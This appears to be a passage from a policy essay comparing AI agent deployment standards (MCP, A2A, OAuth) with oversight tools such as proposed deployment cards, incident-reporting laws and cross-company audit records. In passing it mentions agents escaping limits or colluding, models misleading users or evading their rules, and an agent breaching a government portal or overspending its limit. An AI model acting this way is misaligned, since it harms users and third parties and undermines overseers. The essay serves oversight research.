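Hadfield and colleagues propose a more regular form of disclosure, the model deployment card. Developers already publish "model cards" when they release a model, based mainly on earlier tests. A deployment card would report what happens after release, perhaps every quarter. One part would cover outside use, including misuse, successful attempts to get around a model's rules, and how often models cheat or mislead users. Another would cover use inside the company, including attempts by agents to escape their limits or collude, and how long agents work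 without supervision.

The public would see some of the figures, and auditors or regulators could see the rest. Hadfield and colleagues expect the cost to be modest because developers already collect most of the data. They hope that one company publishing its card will press others to do the same, though a law could eventually require it.

| Scheme | Who reports | What prompts a report | Deadline | Who sees it |
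|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment card (proposed) | AI developer | The end of a quarter | Soon afterwards | The public, with some parts only for auditors or regulators |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a very powerful model | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State officials, who publish anonymous yearly summaries |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a very capable general-purpose model | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
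| EU data protection law | Organisation responsible for personal data | A breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it | The data protection authority, and affected people if the risk is high |

A card could capture problems too small to count as incidents. If a purchasing agent misreported prices in one order out of 1,000, no single order would trigger a report under these laws, but the rate would matter to every supplier. SB 53 has a similar requirement for use inside companies. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The public doesn't receive these summaries, and they needn't include routine errors.

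A card's main weakness is that a developer with poor monitoring would report fewer problems. Before Anthropic found its fourth incident, it would honestly have listed three, and a company that hadn't searched at all could have listed none. With each figure, a company would need to report how many tasks it examined and the method it used, and an auditor would need to check a sample of the tasks where the company found nothing wrong.

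Quarterly totals would also be too slow and too general to help the victim of a break-in. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach by the end of June, a card published in July might have included it in a count of unauthorised actions, but the Australian government couldn't have told from that count that its portal was involved. It needed a direct warning, which existing breach laws mostly don't require from the company whose agent broke in.

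## Deployment and oversight infrastructure compared

Requiring AI companies to warn the victims of their agents would fill one gap in oversight. But deployment tools have gaps too, so judging whether oversight is maturing more slowly means asking the same questions about both kinds of tools.

### How to compare them

Four questions cover most of what "mature" could mean:

- Is the standard settled? A standard counts as settled if its maintainers have published a final version or promised not to break it without notice.
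- How much do people use it?
- Does any law require it?
- How long did it take to get from the first public version to a settled standard?

None of these is enough alone. A finished standard can have no users, and developers used MCP heavily while it was still changing. A missing law also means something different for each group. The pump firm doesn't need a law to adopt a tool that lets its agent work, but it may never let suppliers read its logs unless a law, a court or a big customer forces it to.

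One way to sort the tools is to ask who would notice if each disappeared. Without MCP, many agents would lose access to the programs they use, so MCP is a deployment tool. Without tamper-evident records, agents would work as before and only investigators would notice, so those records are an oversight tool. Without OAuth, the pump firm's agent would need the manager's password, and the marketplace would lose its evidence of which software the manager approved, so OAuth serves both purposes. Web Bot Auth also serves both, because it gets agents past bot defences and shows websites who runs them. So do AP2's mandates, which let an agent buy things while its user is away and record what the user approved.

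### How MCP and A2A spread

David Soria Parra proposed MCP, an open protocol for connecting AI to tools and data, in the summer of 2024 and built it with Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic released it on 25 November. With a common protocol, each agent and each tool has to support it only once, whereas connecting ten agents to ten tools individually could take a hundred custom connections.

OpenAI adopted MCP, the protocol of its competitor Anthropic, in March 2025. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* compares this to Apple's 1998 iMac, which had only USB ports and so forced accessory makers to adopt USB. In December 2025, MCP moved to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, and it had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

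Developers usually add MCP to a program with a software development kit, a ready-made package of code. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of these kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025.

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. A company that wants other people's agents to send it work publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what its agent can do and how to contact it. The pump firm's agent could read a sourcing company's card, send the company a request for seals and track the job under a task identifier. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and in August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. By then, more than 150 organisations backed it, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built it into their cloud services, according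 to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

A2A makes it easier to hand a job to another company than to find out how that company did it. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the agent doing the work is opaque, so the agent that assigned it sees only the results, not the other agent's reasoning, memory or tools. This protects business secrets. But if the pump firm asks for 40 mm seals and gets 45 mm, A2A won't show where the number changed. The task identifier would help an investigator match the two companies' records of the job, but wouldn't link them to the supplier's record of the order that followed.

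MCP's latest major version, from July 2026, tightened the rules for logging in and gave tools a better way to ask the user for confirmation in the middle of a task. Supabase, which hosts databases, wants to use this before an agent runs a query that would delete data. The same release began to retire MCP's own logging feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The loss to oversight is small, because the feature mainly let a tool send diagnostic messages to the agent's software and was never a record that outsiders could rely on.

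### Eleven tools side by side

| Tool | Group | Dates | Stage | Measured use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Deployment | Launched November 2024 | Settled, with a year's notice before features go | Over 700 million downloads in 30 days |
| A2A | Deployment | Launched April 2025; version 1.0 in March 2026 | Settled | About 14 million Python downloads in 30 days |
| Agent discovery at the IETF | Deployment | Session in July 2026 | Drafts, with no working group | None |
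| OAuth | Shared | Nearly two decades old | Settled | 84 per cent of agent sign-ins at one company |
| Web Bot Auth | Shared | Launched in 2025 | One of several competing identity methods | Most downloads of any agent identity effort |
| AP2 mandates | Shared | Launched in 2025 | Version 0.2 | No good count |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Oversight, mostly inside | Work began in April 2024 | In development | Built into monitoring products; no good count |
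| SCITT tamper-evident records | Oversight, outside | Published June 2026 | Settled | No good count for agents |
| AUDIT records across companies | Oversight, outside | First draft May 2026 | Individual draft | None |
| Outside testing of agents | Oversight, outside | Survey at the end of 2025 | No common standard | 3 of 30 widely used agents |
| EU logging duty for high-risk AI | Oversight, outside | Starts December 2027 | Law, postponed | Not yet in force |

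Only the deployment group has tools made for agents that are both settled and in measurable wide use. SCITT is a published standard, but there is no evidence that agents use it widely. OpenTelemetry's conventions have users but no settled version.

Oversight infrastructure has more legal backing than deployment infrastructure. The EU has passed a logging duty and new product liability rules, and California requires some incident reports, while no law requires anyone to use MCP or A2A. However, the EU has postponed the logging duty, and many member states are late in implementing the liability rules. Deployment also needs less legal backing, because lawmakers rarely have to order companies to adopt something profitable, though they may step in when companies can't agree on details. The USB-C plug succeeded on its own merits, but *MCP vs A2A in 2026* notes that similar-looking cables differed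 greatly in speed and power, and that EU rules on a common standard took effect in late 2024.

### A study of 116 open-source projects

The table covers only a few tools. *Agentic AI Momentum Report* (Boysel, 2026), a study for the Agentic AI Foundation, covers 116 open-source projects for building and running agents. It sorts them into five layers, of which "Operations & Safety" is the smallest. "Frameworks & Infrastructure", the code that developers build agents on, has the largest following. Its 34 projects have about 1.5 million stars in total on GitHub, where a star works like a bookmark.

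Operations & Safety nevertheless has the highest average score for security health, at 91 per cent, just ahead of protocols at 90 per cent. The score measures how carefully a project maintains its own code, not how well the software oversees agents. A monitoring tool could score 91 per cent and still miss an agent that spends $5,000 against a $2,000 limit. Boysel notes that, despite the high average score, these projects still had a meaningful backlog of unpatched flaws and took a little over three weeks on average to resolve a reported problem.

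Across all 116 projects, the number of publicly listed, unpatched security flaws grew about 2.6 times in six months, to about 9,200 in June 2026. Frameworks accounted for nearly half, averaging about 137 per project. Some of the increase is probably good news, because automated scanners are finding flaws that already existed. But people who want to hijack agents can use scanners too, and a flaw matters more in software that millions of programs install. Developers appear to be adding to agent software faster than they are securing it, which is a different problem from a shortage of monitoring tools.

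The small size of the safety layer is weaker evidence of a lag than it looks, because the study leaves out closed commercial products, and companies sell a lot of monitoring software that way. Frameworks can also include oversight features, such as requiring a person to approve an action. But the layer mixes safety tools with tools for running agents smoothly, so the number of projects devoted to oversight may be even smaller. The foundation hosts MCP, and the study recommends that other projects consider joining a neutral foundation such as this one. The foundation therefore has a reason to praise the projects it hosts, but no obvious reason to understate the safety layer's size.

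### Downloads and use

MCP has fewer users than its 700 million downloads suggest. Automated tests inflate the count, and AI companies include MCP in their own packages, so a programmer who installs one of those packages can add to the count without choosing MCP.

In August 2026, the website veda.ng used the same method to count downloads of MCP and A2A. Over 30 days, developers downloaded MCP's kit 328 million times from the main site for Python packages and A2A's kit 14 million times, a ratio of about 23 to 1. Veda.ng also found only 803 downloads of an A2A package for JavaScript, but that number is best ignored because A2A's own JavaScript kit has a different name. Veda.ng warns that it may have missed packages because of such naming differences.

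The audit then checked 28 large consumer and business websites for A2A agent cards, which would let strangers' agents find each other, and found none. About a dozen of the sites did have llms.txt, a plain text file that helps language models read a site, so big companies are willing to publish something for AI when it is easy and safe. An agent card is riskier because it advertises an agent that can act. Companies may also use A2A privately with partners, which an outside check can't detect. Still, the absence of cards despite A2A's 150 supporters fits Edwards's finding, based on GitHub stars, downloads and code changes, that announcements are a poor guide to use.

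MCP has a similar gap between supply and use. On 5 December, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) listed 78,140 MCP servers, which give agents access to tools. Download counts were available for 24,806 of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65 per cent of those downloads. No MCP registry publishes how often agents call the servers it lists.

Some companies do report calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August, ChatGPT users' agents were making 98 times as many tool calls through MCP as in January, but it doesn't give the starting number. The email company Resend passed a million calls in a month. At Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor their systems, agents using MCP now make nearly 20 per cent of interactive queries. This figure is the most informative because it measures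 the agents' share of a known activity.

MCP does lead in use, even if download counts exaggerate its lead. A2A's lead is much less certain because, although the standard is stable and has many installations, there is little public evidence that agents from unrelated companies use it to work together.

Oversight, by contrast, can be undercounted. A company that pays Datadog to trace its agents may not add to any public download count, and a bank's fraud checks on agent payments won't appear on GitHub. Inside oversight could therefore be much more widespread than the table suggests. Hidden use is a less convincing explanation for the low figures on outside oversight, because outsiders would know if they could routinely access an agent's records.

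### Sorting the shared tools both ways

Identity tools are the hardest to classify as deployment or oversight infrastructure, because suppliers and investigators both need to know whose token a request carries. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, argues that MCP and A2A leave this old question ("whose token is it?") open when the request reaches the system that has to act on it.

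PostHog's *MCP leaderboard* shows that 83.9 per cent of agent sign-ins to its analytics software use OAuth, and the rest use personal API keys. That is encouraging, but the data cover only one company, whose customers are technically skilled. PostHog also relies on most agents to report which model they run on, so it has better evidence of who logged in than of which model is acting for them.

To test whether the sorting matters, suppose a tool passes only if it is settled and in measurable wide use by agents. MCP and OAuth pass, as does A2A on a generous reading.

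| Treatment of the three shared tools | Deployment tools that pass | Oversight tools that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Count them as deployment | 3 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Count them as oversight | 2 of 3 | 1 of 8 |
| Count them as both | 3 of 6 | 1 of 8 |

Deployment leads in every row, and would still lead if A2A failed. But the fractions depend heavily on which tools the table includes. Adding more of the IETF's unfinished proposals for agent communication would lower deployment's share, and adding commercial monitoring products might raise oversight's if someone counted their users. A safer conclusion is that no tool made for overseeing agents comes close to MCP's measured use, however one classifies OAuth.

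### Slow standards bodies

Part of the gap comes from who writes the standards. Anthropic and Google each released a working protocol without seeking outside approval and later gave it to a neutral foundation. AUDIT's supporters went to the IETF, where people have to agree on the problem before they can form a group to solve it.

The IETF has been just as slow with deployment. At its July 2026 meeting, a session on how agents communicate voted 154 to 51 to form a working group, then 124 to 38 against the proposed scope, according to Forkast. *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the IETF did not adopt the charter for a proposal on how agents find each other, even though the proposal had 12 drafts behind it. A third session on agents that week also ended without a result. Meanwhile, SCITT, an oversight standard, was published. There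 is therefore no sign that oversight moves more slowly than deployment within the IETF.

The stalled deployment work does less damage, though. The chairs of the July communication session said a new group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them, according to IETF minutes (2026). Developers can keep using both protocols while the IETF argues, but someone who wants to trace an order through three companies has no equally popular protocol to use in the meantime.

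No large company has released one, although companies can, when it suits them, write records that outsiders can check, as Google did with AP2 and as Mastercard and Google did with Verifiable Intent. Banks and shops had a reason to want those records, because they may have to pay for a bad purchase. Firms have no such customers for a record that mainly helps strangers make claims against them. Oversight seems to develop quickly where the party that needs it can refuse the transaction, which is close to what Chan's argument implies. Making tracing across companies standard would take a buyer as important to agents as Apple was to USB.

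### A late start or slow progress

Oversight tools could also look immature simply because people started on them later, and this explains some of the gap for outside oversight. Kühlewind and Birkholz published their first AUDIT draft in May 2026, 18 months after MCP's launch and 13 months after A2A's, so it would be unfair to expect AUDIT to be as widely used already.

Comparing A2A and AUDIT at the same age is fairer. Google tagged the first numbered release of A2A within six weeks of announcing it and gave the project to the Linux Foundation within three months. Six months after its first draft, AUDIT had a 90-minute session and placeholder names for its fields. AUDIT is behind where A2A was at that age, but A2A had Google's engineers and an existing product plan, while AUDIT is meant to connect many systems that its supporters don't control.

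OpenTelemetry's group began work on AI conventions seven months before Anthropic released MCP, and the conventions were still in development after more than two years, so a late start can't explain the delay. One reason is that people can't agree on how to record an MCP call until MCP exists, so every new way for agents to act creates more work for the people who write logging standards. MCP's July version changed how every request works, and software that recorded the old requests may have needed changes too. Some delay is probably unavoidable as long as the deployment tools keep changing, though the twelve months' notice that MCP now gives before removing a feature should help.

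AUDIT's first public version came about a year after A2A's. By December 2026, A2A had been stable for nine months and AUDIT was not yet stable, and that gap will grow until AUDIT or a similar standard is ready. A gap of a year or two is short compared with those for cars, such as the 49 years in which Missouri issued licences without driving tests. But MCP's downloads grew nearly eightfold in one year, so far more agents may be acting without good outside records by the time such a standard arrives.

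### Oversight by insiders and by strangers

The evidence that inside oversight lags behind deployment is weak, since firms can already buy monitoring products and limit what their agents may do. Some inside oversight, such as MCP's new confirmation requests, is even built into a deployment tool because customers ask for it.

Outside oversight is clearly behind MCP, but less clearly behind deployment tools that have to work between organisations with no existing relationship. Few unrelated companies seem to hand jobs to each other's agents through A2A, and nobody has settled how agents should find each other or prove whom they act for. Tools spread fastest when one organisation can adopt them alone, or when the two sides already have an account or a contract. MCP and monitoring products can be adopted in these ways, while agent cards and AUDIT records require unrelated organisations to cooperate.

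The important difference is that missing deployment infrastructure is easier to work around than missing oversight infrastructure. An agent that can't find a supplier's agent card can open the supplier's website and pay with a virtual card, so agents already do business with strangers without the missing deployment standards. A supplier that can't trace a bad order has no easy alternative, because getting records from other companies or going to court can cost more than the order is worth.
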